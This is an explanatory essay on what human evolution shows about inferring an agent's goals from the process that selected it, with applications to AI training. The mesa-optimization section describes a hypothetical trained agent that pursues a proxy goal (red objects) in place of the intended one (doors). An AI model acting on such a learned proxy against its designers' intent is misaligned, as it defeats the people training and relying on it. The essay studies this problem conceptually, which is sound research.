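# What the Evolution of Human Intelligence Shows About Inferring Goals from Intelligence

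## The question and the terms it needs

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more surviving offspring than other members of the species. It acted on the ancestors of humans for billions of years and favored traits only for their effect on reproduction. Yet people use contraception, adopt unrelated children, and, in some religious orders, take vows of celibacy. Humans are the most intelligent animals on Earth and have known since Darwin how selection made them, but few have concluded that they ought to have as many descendants as possible.

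Biologists, philosophers and people who work on AI safety have all used this mismatch to draw lessons about what agents want. An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The lessons may apply to AI because training an AI system resembles natural selection in at least one respect. Both are selection processes, which keep some variants and discard others according to how they score. The lessons concern two inferences that people easily confuse.

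The capability inference is an inference from an agent's intelligence to its goals. Here, capability and intelligence both mean how well an agent can bring about outcomes across many tasks. An employer makes this inference when he concludes from an applicant's brilliance that she must want to run the company one day. He could be wrong, because she may instead want a job that lets her be home by five.

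The selection inference is a conclusion about what an agent wants, drawn from what a process selected it for. Suppose the same employer promotes sales staff strictly by how much they sell, then concludes that the people at the top must care about the company's sales. Some may, but others care about their commission or about beating a rival, and would have been promoted just as fast.

Either inference can fail while the other holds. Dog breeders have long kept the puppies that were gentle with people, and most dogs do seem to like people, so the selection inference works well enough for dogs. The capability inference fails for them, because a stranger who knew only how clever a dog was could not tell whether it would be friendly or bite. Nobody has tried to breed dogs that can outthink people, but the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist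 about AI, expects that breeders who selected for loyalty as well as intelligence would still get roughly loyal dogs.

For the opposite case, suppose that every mind that reasons well enough comes to care about moral good, as some philosophers have believed. An observer could then read part of a mind's goals off its intelligence, and would go wrong by reading them off its history, whether that history had favoured winning at cards or predicting the weather. (The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, denies that intelligence has this effect.)

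The human case tests the selection inference directly, since biologists know what evolution selected for and anyone can observe what people want. It bears less directly on the capability inference. It shows that high intelligence did not lead people to adopt one particular goal, fitness, but leaves open whether intelligence favours some other goal.

### Fitness, criteria and goals

Fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating it as the average number of offspring produced by animals of a given design, rather than the number one individual has. If lightning kills one identical twin before he has children and the other twin has five, the two have the same fitness in this sense because they have the same inherited design.

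Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by relatedness, because relatives are likely to carry copies of the same genes. The weight for a full sibling is one half. A woman whose help lets her sister raise two extra children gains as much inclusive fitness as she would by raising one more child herself. Childlessness alone therefore does not show that a person's behaviour works against their inclusive fitness.

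A selection criterion is what a selection process scores by. It is fitness in natural selection, and in AI training it is either the loss, a measure of error that training pushes down, or the reward, a score that training pushes up. Most current systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) slightly in the direction that improves the score. A language model first goes through this process in pretraining, where it learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text.

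It is easy to misdescribe a selection criterion. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives the example of breeders who select the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop and end up with aggressive hens that make their neighbours lay less. The breeders wanted productive hens, but they scored each hen's output in the company of others, which bullying raises.

The optimist uses the same looseness to defend the selection inference. People say that dairy farmers breed cows for milk, though the farmers could also be said to breed for fitness, since the cows that reproduce are by definition the fit ones. By the same standard, natural selection bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. People do want most of those things, so on this description selection got roughly what it selected for. But the inference predicts something only if the list of what selection bred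 for is written before looking at what humans want. Somebody who writes the list afterward can make the inference succeed every time.

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Suppose a man takes the bus across town every Sunday to see a friend whose company he wants for its own sake. The bus ride is an instrumental goal and the friend's company is a terminal one. If the friend moves in next door, the man stops taking the bus but keeps visiting. An observer often cannot tell the two kinds of goal apart from behaviour in ordinary conditions until a change breaks the link between them.

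A proxy is something that correlated with the selection criterion during selection and that the agent came to want instead of the criterion itself. Commission is a proxy for sales staff. It rises with the company's sales as long as customers pay their bills. If the company starts paying commission when a customer signs, some staff will sign customers who cannot pay.

### How strongly an observation counts

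The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose a woman wonders whether it rained in the night. Before looking out, she puts the chance at one in four, which is odds of 1 to 3. Then she sees that the pavement is wet. The pavement is wet after 90 per cent of rainy nights and, because of the street cleaners, after 10 per cent of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Multiplying her odds by 9 gives 9 to 3, so the probability of rain is now three in four. She also sees the newspaper on the step. It arrives every morning in any weather, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds don't change.

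An observation can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still not be evidence for it, as with the newspaper and the hypothesis of rain. Anyone who cites humans as evidence against the selection inference therefore needs to estimate how probable creatures like us would be if selection usually instilled its own criterion as a goal, and how probable they would be if it usually did not.

### From evolutionary psychology to machine learning

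In the 1970s and 1980s many biologists and anthropologists modelled the behaviour of animals and people as an effort to maximize fitness. Some took the model almost literally. Robin Dunbar, whom Symons quotes, suggested in 1988 that the varied social systems within a species might all follow from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

The opposition came from a new school, evolutionary psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces the school to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby joined Donald Symons in California. Its central idea was the adaptation, an inherited feature that spread because it solved a particular problem for past generations. Symons argued that a brain cannot contain a rule like Dunbar's, just as a working chess program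 cannot consist of the single rule "win". The program needs ways to generate moves and compare positions, and a brain needs mechanisms for particular jobs, such as recognizing faces or choosing food. Symons concluded that the brain's design contains no general "reproductive striving", and that there is none behind the design either, because natural selection has no wishes.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that people mistake the "goal" of evolution for the goal of the organism because selection resembles some mechanisms in the mind. Both work by feedback. Under selection, designs that reproduce better become more common, so a population changes as if it were heading for a target. The mental mechanisms really do steer towards a target, which the mind represents. Tooby and Cosmides thought people make this mistake readily because thinking in terms of purposes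 comes so naturally; even physicists will say in conversation that a particle wants to decay.

In practice, the schools differed in how they handled behaviour that does no good. Symons cites a report on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, some of whom would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home, for half a day's supply of tobacco and cannabis. Researchers who expected people to maximize fitness had to look for a hidden benefit. Symons saw no need to look for one, because there is no reason to expect mechanisms that evolved without these drugs to handle them well.

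As Symons acknowledges, the other side denied that people consciously try to maximize fitness. Richard Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, had written that culture tracks the interests of the genes imprecisely, but much more closely than one might have imagined. Alexander (1990) held that selection must have shaped what people tend to learn as well as their ability to learn it. Tooby and Cosmides warned against sorting individuals into two camps, since nearly everyone in the field used both sets of ideas at one time or another. Neither school held that fitness is a conscious terminal goal for people. The two schools disagreed mostly about how well behaviour tracks fitness, and whether that tracking explains anything.

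Tooby and Cosmides later put their view in a sentence that became known well beyond biology: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, built on it in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). He began with taste. A liking for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories fifty thousand years ago and leads them to ice cream now, and no one who deliberately aimed at inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless starving. He then extended the point to things that people make. A toaster does not redesign itself when someone forces a whole loaf into it, and a cross-head screwdriver does not change shape to fit a flat-head screw. The purpose was in the designer's mind, and the tool has only the shape that the purpose helped to cause. The argument does not depend on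 biology, and it applies to a mind produced by any selection process.

The comparison between human evolution and AI training circulated for years, partly under the name "optimization daemons", before Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave it a technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is "*optimized* to do" from what it "*optimizes* for", and observe that a system may not optimize for anything. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense. If the network it produces also works by such a search, the network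 is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word that they gloss as "below"). The base objective is the criterion used to select the network, and the mesa-objective is the goal of the network's own search.

The selection inference assumes that the base objective, B, and the mesa-objective, M, coincide, but they can differ. We can assume for simplicity that the network always finds the behaviour that is best by M. Training then picks the network whose behaviour scores best by B. M affects that score only through the behaviour it leads to, so every M that produces the right behaviour during training does equally well. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may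 competently head for the red objects. Redness would then be a proxy in the sense defined above.

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an example from outside computing. Natural selection corresponds to the base optimizer and human brains to the mesa-optimizers, while plants only carry out responses that selection fixed in advance. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives general readers an everyday example. Evolution gave the author hunger, and he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. People who pursue their own objectives in new ways can have very low evolutionary fitness, and Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example.

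In a footnote to this passage, Hubinger and colleagues write that the situation with evolution is more complicated than they have presented it, and that they "do not expect" their analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative way to explain the concepts and, "to some extent", as an existence proof. An existence proof shows that something can happen but not how often, and they rest their case about machine learning on separate arguments.

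Others have relied more heavily on the comparison. In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist calls human evolution his empirical evidence because, he says, it is the only known case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence. He grants that natural selection and gradient descent differ but thinks the differences are irrelevant to his conclusion. The optimist had hoped for evidence about AI and complains of having heard the same analogy to an unrelated field for fifteen years.

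## Whether humans pursue fitness

People who argue about whether humans pursue fitness often have different claims in mind. The as-if claim is that people behaved as if they were maximizing fitness in the conditions under which our ancestors evolved. The wanting claim is that people have some idea of fitness, however rough, and want more of it. The terminal claim adds that they want it for its own sake.

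Dandelions want nothing, but they scatter their seeds about as well as if they had planned to, so something like the as-if claim is true of them. A king who wants many grandsons so that no rival can take the throne wants something close to fitness, but only as an instrumental goal. He would be content with one grandson if he found a safer way to keep the throne.

Applied to humans, the selection inference leads to the terminal claim. Evidence that our ancestors behaved as if they maximized fitness does little to confirm that claim, because creatures that wanted quite different things could have behaved the same way.

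### What it means to give an organism a goal

Biologists often write as if organisms had goals, and the philosopher Samir Okasha published a book in 2018 about what justifies this. Jonathan Birch's review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, gives the example of a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*. At the end of each day, some workers seal the nest from the outside. They die in the cold, but their sisters inside are more likely to survive. It is hard to describe this behavior without saying that the workers sacrifice themselves to protect the nest.

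Okasha thinks such language has a scientific basis when an organism's adaptations all seem to contribute to one purpose, namely reproduction or inclusive fitness. Many organisms are also goal-directed in a more ordinary sense, because they reach the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. Birch gives this flexibility a larger role than Okasha does. He points out that the parts of a watch also serve a single purpose, yet nobody finds it useful to treat a watch as an agent. A flexible animal faces something like real choices, which biologists can then judge by the standard of inclusive fitness.

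On both accounts, a biologist can assign the goal without supposing that the animal has any idea of it, so the ants need no concept of a sister. A biologist who says in this sense that humans have the goal of maximizing inclusive fitness is making only the as-if claim, not a claim about what humans want. Okasha does not apply even as-if goals to natural selection itself, which he thinks reliably maximizes a quantity only under restrictive assumptions.

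The as-if claim needs care, because selection can favour animals that pass up a higher expected number of offspring. Birch gives an example from the economist Arthur Robson. Animals of type A have either 9 offspring or 1, with equal probability, and animals of type B have either 8 or 1. Type A therefore averages more offspring, 5 against 4.5. But suppose that the weather decides the outcome for all the A animals together, while the outcome for each B animal is independent. Over one good year and one bad year, the A animals multiply by 9 and then by 1, for a total of 9. The B animals multiply by 4.5 in both years, for a total of about 20. Selection favours type B, even though an animal trying to maximize its expected number of offspring should choose A's gamble. Birch describes this as a conflict of interest between a gene and the animal that carries it. So even a perfectly adapted population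 need not behave as if each member were maximizing its expected number of offspring.

### Small families and later descendants

People in rich countries have fewer children than they could raise. This alone does not show that they fail to maximize fitness, because parents who have fewer children sometimes leave more descendants. Parents who spread food and attention over too many children may lose some of them, or raise children who have few of their own. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, illustrates this with a "Darwinian demon" that reproduces at the maximum rate and would not succeed in the real world.

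*When fecundity does not equal fitness* presents evidence of such a trade-off in Finland in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The law required parish clergymen to keep accurate records of births and deaths, so the researchers could count each woman's children and grandchildren in a population without modern medicine. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) reviews work on other traditional societies. It reports some evidence that family sizes there come close to the number that leaves the most descendants, though not every study agrees. It also reports that richer men in many pre-industrial societies had more children. These findings partly support the as-if claim, but they come from farmers and foragers of recent centuries, and researchers can only assume that earlier populations behaved similarly.

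Researchers have proposed two explanations for small families in rich societies. On the adaptive hypothesis, parents who have few children can give each child more education and wealth, and over several generations these advantages lead to more descendants than a large family would produce. On the rival hypothesis, the advantages are real but never lead to more descendants. To decide between the two, researchers have to count descendants over several generations.

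Goodman and her co-authors started with the records of 14,192 births at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They excluded people who could not be traced or had emigrated permanently, which left 13,672. They used Swedish registers to follow nearly all of these people and their descendants to the end of 2009. The cohort members' parents had 3.2 children on average, the cohort members had 1.7, and the cohort members' children had 1.8.

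People who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely a group is spread around its average.) Their family incomes were a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. The benefits were greatest in families already well off, and most of these benefits persisted, in weaker form, among the grandchildren and great-grandchildren of the original parents. But the descendants of small families were fewer, and they did not make up for this with greater reproductive success.

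Many of the great-grandchildren had not finished having children, so a simple count would have been misleading. For each living descendant of a cohort member, the researchers estimated the number of children still to come at Swedish birth and death rates of 2009, multiplied it by relatedness, and added up the results. Suppose a woman's own children are past having children, two of her grandchildren will each have one more child, and her baby great-granddaughter will have two. Her score is 2 × 1 × ¼ plus 1 × 2 × ⅛, or 0.75. A person's number of children strongly predicted this score, the opposite of what the adaptive hypothesis implies.

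The Swedish parents were not randomly assigned to have small families, and the researchers could adjust only for recorded differences, such as the mother's age and marital status. For the adaptive hypothesis to hold, though, the unrecorded differences would have to mask a benefit to reproduction without masking the benefit to schooling. Goodman and colleagues also cite earlier studies of modern populations in which small families helped children's education or wealth without raising their survival or fertility. Those earlier samples were smaller and less representative, and included men recruited at service stations, American military personnel and German physicians. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) likewise concluded that people in modern economies appear to have fewer children, and to produce and consume more wealth, than would maximize fitness.

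Later work complicates the relation between wealth and children. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* (Alvergne and Lummaa, 2014) reports that, among women past childbearing age, reproductive success was lowest in the cities but rose with wealth in every region. National averages can hide such a pattern. Suppose that in the country poor women have four children and rich women five, while in the city poor women have two and rich women three. If nine in ten rich women live in the city and nine in ten poor women in the country, rich women average 3.2 children nationally and poor women 3.8. In *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (2022), by contrast, Chilean women of higher social position had fewer children even after the analysis allowed for region. The Mongolian result suggests that people in some modern settings still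 turn resources into children, but it doesn't show that the richest women had as many as would have maximized their fitness.

Some uncertainty remains, partly because researchers long neglected the question. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists assumed that people in industrial societies were unlikely to maximize fitness, which may be one reason they studied them so little. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* still lists whether low fertility is adaptive as an unresolved question. The Swedish study, however, tested the adaptive hypothesis directly over several generations and found evidence against it. That is a reason not to extend the as-if claim to modern conditions, but it doesn't affect the claim about ancestral conditions.

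### Contraception, donation and other hard cases

Birth rates are weaker evidence about whether people want fitness, because people might want it and misjudge how to get it. A couple might believe, for example, that one well-educated child will leave more descendants than four. Better tests come from cases where people can easily see what would raise their fitness.

Contraception, the usual example of people not pursuing fitness, is weaker evidence than it seems, because a couple who use it to delay a birth until they can feed the child may leave more descendants. The informative cases are healthy, prosperous people who never want children. Goal-directed behaviour adjusts to obstacles, as when a hungry man who finds one shop closed goes to another. If people pursued fitness in this way, they would treat contraception as an obstacle to work around rather than pay for it.

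Sperm donation is a cleaner test because it takes so little effort. A man who gives up a few hours and passes some medical tests may father several children whom other people will raise. Many countries limit how many families one donor can help, but the limit often allows more children than most men raise themselves. Even a man who wanted fitness only mildly, alongside many other things, should want to donate. Yet few men seek it out, and clinics in the United States pay donors. Some men hesitate because they would never know their children, which is a reason for someone who wants to be a father but not for someone who wants only to spread his genes.

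Egg donation gives weaker evidence. A donor has to take hormones for several days and have minor surgery, so a woman could want fitness to some extent and still reasonably decline. Neither kind of donation existed in ancestral conditions, so neither counts against the as-if claim.

Adoption, too, may serve fitness in some cases. A woman who takes in her dead sister's children may raise her inclusive fitness. A man who looks after his partner's children from an earlier marriage may also raise his, though less directly. *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) models men's care as depending on its effect on the man's relationship as well as its benefit to the child, and a lasting relationship can lead to further children. A couple who adopt a stranger's baby are harder to reconcile with the claim that people want fitness. They may be unable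 to have children themselves, but they could have spent the same money and years on nieces and nephews, and they chose to adopt because they wanted a child to bring up.

Dynasties are the best evidence that humans do pursue fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell asks what drove the old nobility, who talked so much about bloodlines, if not something like fitness. Noble families did plan marriages and heirs over generations, and many of them said they wanted descendants. That is closer to wanting fitness than anything most people do now. Still, many of these families left the estate to the eldest son and sent daughters into convents, which kept the property together but meant fewer grandchildren. The childless Roman emperor Nerva adopted Trajan, who was not related to him, and left him the empire. These choices are easier to understand if people wanted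 their house, its name and its power to last, usually through biological heirs but through an adopted one when there were none.

People who learn evolutionary theory provide a further test of the terminal claim. The biologist William Hamilton set out the idea of inclusive fitness in 1964. Earlier generations could want many descendants but could hardly have wanted inclusive fitness under that description. If a wish for fitness lay behind students' other wishes, learning about inclusive fitness would show them how to get what they already wanted, and some of their plans would change. Evolutionary biologists have had decades to respond to Hamilton's idea, but they are not known to have unusually large families.

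Cannell points to people who consciously try to maximize their fitness, and in a population of billions there are bound to be some. These exceptions refute the claim that no human wants fitness, but they don't show that humans generally do.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, considers whether humans pursue fitness by imagining two offers. In the first, someone proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that provides the same fitness benefits more efficiently. If losing the enjoyment would make you less attractive to mates, they will adjust you in other ways to compensate exactly. Soares would refuse. In the second, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that works as hard as possible for the inclusive fitness of your genes. This should sound like one of the best offers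 anyone could make to somebody whose only terminal goal was fitness, but most people would find it abhorrent.

These refusals rule out fitness as a person's only or overriding terminal goal. A person could still have a mild wish for fitness among other wishes, since people can care about something without being willing to make large sacrifices for it. Sperm donation is a better test of a mild wish.

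Soares also asks whether you would stop loving your children if they moved from flesh into silicon and no longer had genomes, and he expects that you would not. A reader objected that the history of selection does not settle whether "fitness" should mean copying genomes or copying information of any kind, so a silicon child might still count. This objection weakens the silicon example but not the other offers, which do not depend on what the genes are made of.

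### Whether success in numbers answers the question

Cannell's main objection is that people who focus on condoms overlook how successfully humans have reproduced. He thinks human evolution optimizes for something like the number of copies of human genes. He estimates that humans have done more than ten thousand times as well by that measure as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to lead species away from reproducing, he argues, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that died out, but he knows of none. He also notes that people have had forms of contraception for thousands of years. In his view, a species can succeed even if most of its members don't reproduce.

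Soares replies to arguments of this kind that people regularly trade fitness for other things. Cannell can accept this, and says himself that a mind designed only to calculate fitness would probably have been a stupid design. His objection is about the results of human wants, so it remains just as doubtful that humans pursue fitness as a terminal goal. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, a dialogue about the dispute, argues from Cannell's side that human genes have made a great many copies of themselves without people needing to have that goal.

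Other readers dispute the score itself, because selection inside a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which can happen while the species shrinks. One commenter on Cannell's post, TekhneMakre, describes two genes. Carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than non-carriers, but each copy of A in the population slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. Carriers of gene B have slightly fewer offspring, but each copy slightly raises everyone's reproduction. A count of total gene copies would favour B, but over time every animal comes to carry A and B disappears, even if the species then dies out.

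Cannell answers that a species full of A may lose out to other species, so selection also acts on larger groups. TekhneMakre responds that the vast majority of selection happens between genes in the same population. If so, human population size is a poor measure of the criterion by which selection shaped human minds. It does show that the things people want, such as food, safety and living children, kept leading to reproduction for a very long time as people got better at getting them.

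Cannell also argues that if too many people stopped reproducing, the genes of those who consciously pursue fitness would spread until the problem corrected itself. *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* models a version of this process. Something in the environment lowers the birth rate, people who inherit a tendency to have more children leave more descendants, and fertility recovers over the generations. The paper treated a then-recent rise in fertility in developed countries as the start of such a recovery, but birth rates in most of these countries have since fallen. The mechanism could still work over a longer period, but it would only show what people may want in the future. It would also favour any motive that leads to more children, and a strong love of babies would do that just as well as a wish to maximize fitness.

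### Whether fitness was ever the target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that people misdescribe selection when they say that evolution selected humans for fitness and that humans now want other things.

Sotala imagines breeding a hundred moths for light colour. A single gene has a light version and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. Of the 200 copies, 120 are light and 80 are dark. He breeds from all the moths with two light copies, three quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. If every chosen moth passes on a hundred copies, the next generation receives 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of each version is the number of copies passed on per original copy, which is 45 for light and 32.5 for dark. Sotala was selecting for light moths, and these figures measure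 how strongly. He thinks it would be odd to say that he had been selecting for fitness. As with the dairy farmers' cows, the chosen animals are the fitter ones by definition.

The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting. In England, dark peppered moths spread when factory soot blackened the cities, and light ones spread again once the air was cleaner. On Sotala's account, selection had different targets at different times. *Concepts of fitness and selection* agrees with him on the meaning of "fitness". It goes through four major definitions and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

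Sotala then applies this to human motives. Selection favoured people who enjoyed sex, wanted children and cared for them, and people still do all of these things. He disputes Yudkowsky's suggestion that modern technology, including contraception, broke a link that had held until then. Foragers have long limited their families by killing or abandoning newborns. He quotes an anthropological survey which reports that the Ache of Paraguay did this to about a fifth of their children, and that researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. The desire for sex was therefore never enough to produce surviving children. Parents also had to want to keep them, and they weighed that wish against food, safety and the burden of carrying small children on the move. Sotala thinks people today weigh the same desires in different circumstances. He cites a 2022 study in which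 only 22 per cent of those polled neither had children nor wanted any.

The best reply, from a commenter on the post, concerns the direction of causation. If a breeder chose between light and dark moths by drawing a colour from a hat, that colour would become the fitter one because she had chosen it. In the English cities, dark moths spread because soot hid them from birds, so they lived to reproduce. When the soot went, the favoured colour changed, but the favoured moths were still the ones that survived and reproduced. Somebody who knows this can predict which colour will spread in a new environment, which would be impossible from only a list of the colours selection has favoured so far.

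Another reader makes a similar point about fur. In animals that live through cold and warm periods, selection has favoured one rule throughout, which is to grow long fur if it is cold and short fur otherwise, even though it may seem to favour long fur at one time and short fur at another. Some animals do follow such a rule. Adding more and more conditions could in principle produce an enormous rule that spells out fitness itself.

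In the exchange, Sotala conceded that a motive can persist after its consequences for fitness have changed, so it need not keep producing the effects that a process once favoured it for. He rejected a stronger conclusion, which he had found in other people's writing, that human behaviour now has practically nothing to do with what selection favoured. The commenter replied that he had only ever needed the weaker point. By then they disagreed little about what humans want. Both thought that people have roughly the desires that selection gave them, and neither thought that fitness is among those desires.

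They still disagreed about how to judge the outcome. If the target was caring about one's children, selection largely succeeded, since most parents care about their children for their own sake. If the target was inclusive fitness, selection produced people who want some of the things that usually increase fitness but pass up easy opportunities to increase it further. The commenter's argument supports inclusive fitness as the better account of the criterion, because it explains why selection favoured caring parents.

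Selection favoured human traits for their effect on inclusive fitness, and in ancestral conditions human behaviour probably served fitness fairly well. But hardly anyone wants inclusive fitness for its own sake, and people who understand it rarely give up much to get more of it. Most people do want several things for their own sake that used to lead to fitness, including living children. These wants still lead to fitness often enough that most people become parents.

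## Why selection for fitness produced other goals

People want things other than fitness partly because their distant ancestors had no concept of reproduction and so could not want it. But even an animal that understood reproduction might have left fewer descendants if it had wanted only descendants. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when that would happen.

### Behaviour came before the concept

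A squirrel can find plenty of food for most of the year and still starve in winter. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this problem to explain how instincts arise. Among the ancestors of squirrels, those with a slight urge to hide nuts were slightly more likely to survive until spring and mate. Their offspring inherited the urge, and over many generations it became a compulsion. A squirrel can hide nuts without knowing that winter is coming or that it will eat them later.

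A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes could in principle decide to store nuts as part of a plan. It might even do better than real squirrels, which several studies found fail to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them. But such a plan requires an understanding of winter, eating and mating, and of how they are connected. The squirrel's ancestors had to survive winter long before any of them had a brain capable of this.

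The human taste for sugar has a similar history. To make people want nutritious food for its own sake, selection would have needed genes that build a concept of health, supply knowledge of which flavours go with healthy food, and connect this knowledge to wanting. It was much easier to connect sweetness to an existing pleasure system. This was enough as long as liking sweetness led people to scarce calories.

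This missing-concept explanation accounts well for how our wants began, but less well for why they stayed the same. People have long known that sex leads to children, so they could have wanted many descendants. Selection could then have strengthened that want and weakened the older ones, unless the older ones served a purpose that the new one could not.

### Selection as an employer

Economists study a similar division of labour in firms. The owner of a firm wants profit, but the manager knows much more about its daily business, so the owner leaves many decisions to him and writes a contract that gives him reasons to decide well. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) applies this principal-agent model to evolution. Natural selection is the principal, like the owner, and the individual animal is the agent, like the manager. The animal has a utility function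 in place of a contract, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the animal wants it. The model is shorthand for a long process in which animals with more useful wants leave more offspring than the others.

Animals need some freedom to decide because local conditions change too fast for selection to keep up. Robson and Robalino imagine an animal that can look for several foods in several places, with a different chance of success for each combination. Selection could have fixed where the animal looks and for how long if those chances had stayed the same for long enough, but when they are new, the animal has to learn them. It does best if it values each mixture of foods by the rate at which it produces offspring, and works out how to get the best mixture.

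An animal like this wants food exactly in proportion to what food does for its fitness. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) reached a similar result for bandit problems, in which a gambler learns the odds of slot machines by playing them. Individuals whose utility comes from the rate of producing expected offspring can adapt quickly to any odds. They can even do as well as possible with a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities. Any rule that does as well as possible for all odds must work as if it contained this utility function.

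When an animal's utility does follow its expected number of offspring, this supports only the claim that the animal acts as if offspring were its goal. Suppose a fish adds 0.06 to the animal's expected number of offspring and a handful of berries adds 0.02. The animal should then want the fish three times as much as the berries, but it can do so without thinking about offspring.

According to Robson and Robalino, an animal that wanted the offspring themselves, and had to learn from experience which foods produce them, would have too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An animal with no initial preference tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and chooses at random after a tie. It commits to the wrong option a third of the time. Animals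 born with a preference for A average 5/3 offspring, while those that experiment average 14/9 after they have committed. If this difference persisted for ten generations, the line born preferring A would grow to about twice the size of the other.

Real differences between foods are usually much smaller. Suppose eating a certain root raises a person's chance of having a surviving child from 0.50 to 0.51. To detect this from births alone, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, researchers would have to follow about 39,000 people who ate the root and as many who did not. Nobody could learn this from their own children, and even a tribe that pooled its memories would need careful records of tens of thousands of people.

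Selection can act on the difference even if nobody keeps records. Suppose that one person in a thousand inherits a liking for the root, that only those people eat it, and that they leave 1.02 times as many surviving children as everyone else. On the simplest model of inheritance, half the population will have the liking after about 350 generations, provided chance does not eliminate it early on. They will eat the root because they enjoy it, without anyone having found out that it helps.

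### What the individual cannot know

A creature that understood how food leads to children would not need to learn this from its own births. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) therefore considers an individual who reasons perfectly but lacks some of the facts.

In their model, the individual takes an action, x. Its number of offspring, adjusted for quality, is y, which depends on x and the state of the world. Two signals carry information about that state. One, s, covers whatever stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food. The other, t, covers what the individual observes when it acts, such as the position and strength of its prey. Selection has had time to adjust the individual's wants to s, but only the individual observes t. The problem is to find a utility function that leads the individual to choose the best action given both signals.

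The problem would be easy to solve if the individual also knew s, because it could simply want offspring, so that its utility U equalled y. But people are not born with such knowledge. In Rayo and Robson's example, a couple's children benefit if the parents' immune systems are compatible. No one is born knowing this, but people with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to each other. The problem would also be easy to solve if wants could vary with every detail of t, because selection could then make the individual want exactly the right action in each situation. Such an individual would be an automaton with an immense list of instructions, and people do not work that way, since they constantly draw conclusions from what they see and change their plans.

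Rayo and Robson therefore assume that the individual does not know s and that its utility function does not vary with t. They prove that wanting offspring alone is then almost never best. An individual who wants only offspring has to choose by t, so it would do the same thing whatever s was. But the best action does depend on s, so the individual's choice can be the best one for at most one value of s. The utility function that works has the form

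U = y + α(x, s).

The term α(x, s) is a liking or dislike for the action itself, and its strength depends on what the ancestors' experience showed.

Their simplest example has a convenient formula. Suppose that fitness falls with the square of the distance between the action and the ideal action, and let λ be the precision of s as a share of the total precision of s and t. The best choice given both signals is λs + (1 − λ)t, and a utility function that produces it is

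U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − s)².

Suppose a man is deciding how close to go to a lion. Ancestral experience suggests staying 100 metres away, but this lion looks sleepy, and he judges 20 metres about right. If ancestral experience is three times as precise as his own judgement, λ is 3/4, and the best distance is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20, or 80 metres. If he wanted only offspring, he would go to 20 metres. If he also dislikes departing from 100 metres, with a weight of 3, he will stop at 80 metres because he feels uneasy any closer, even though he knows nothing about his ancestors' experience.

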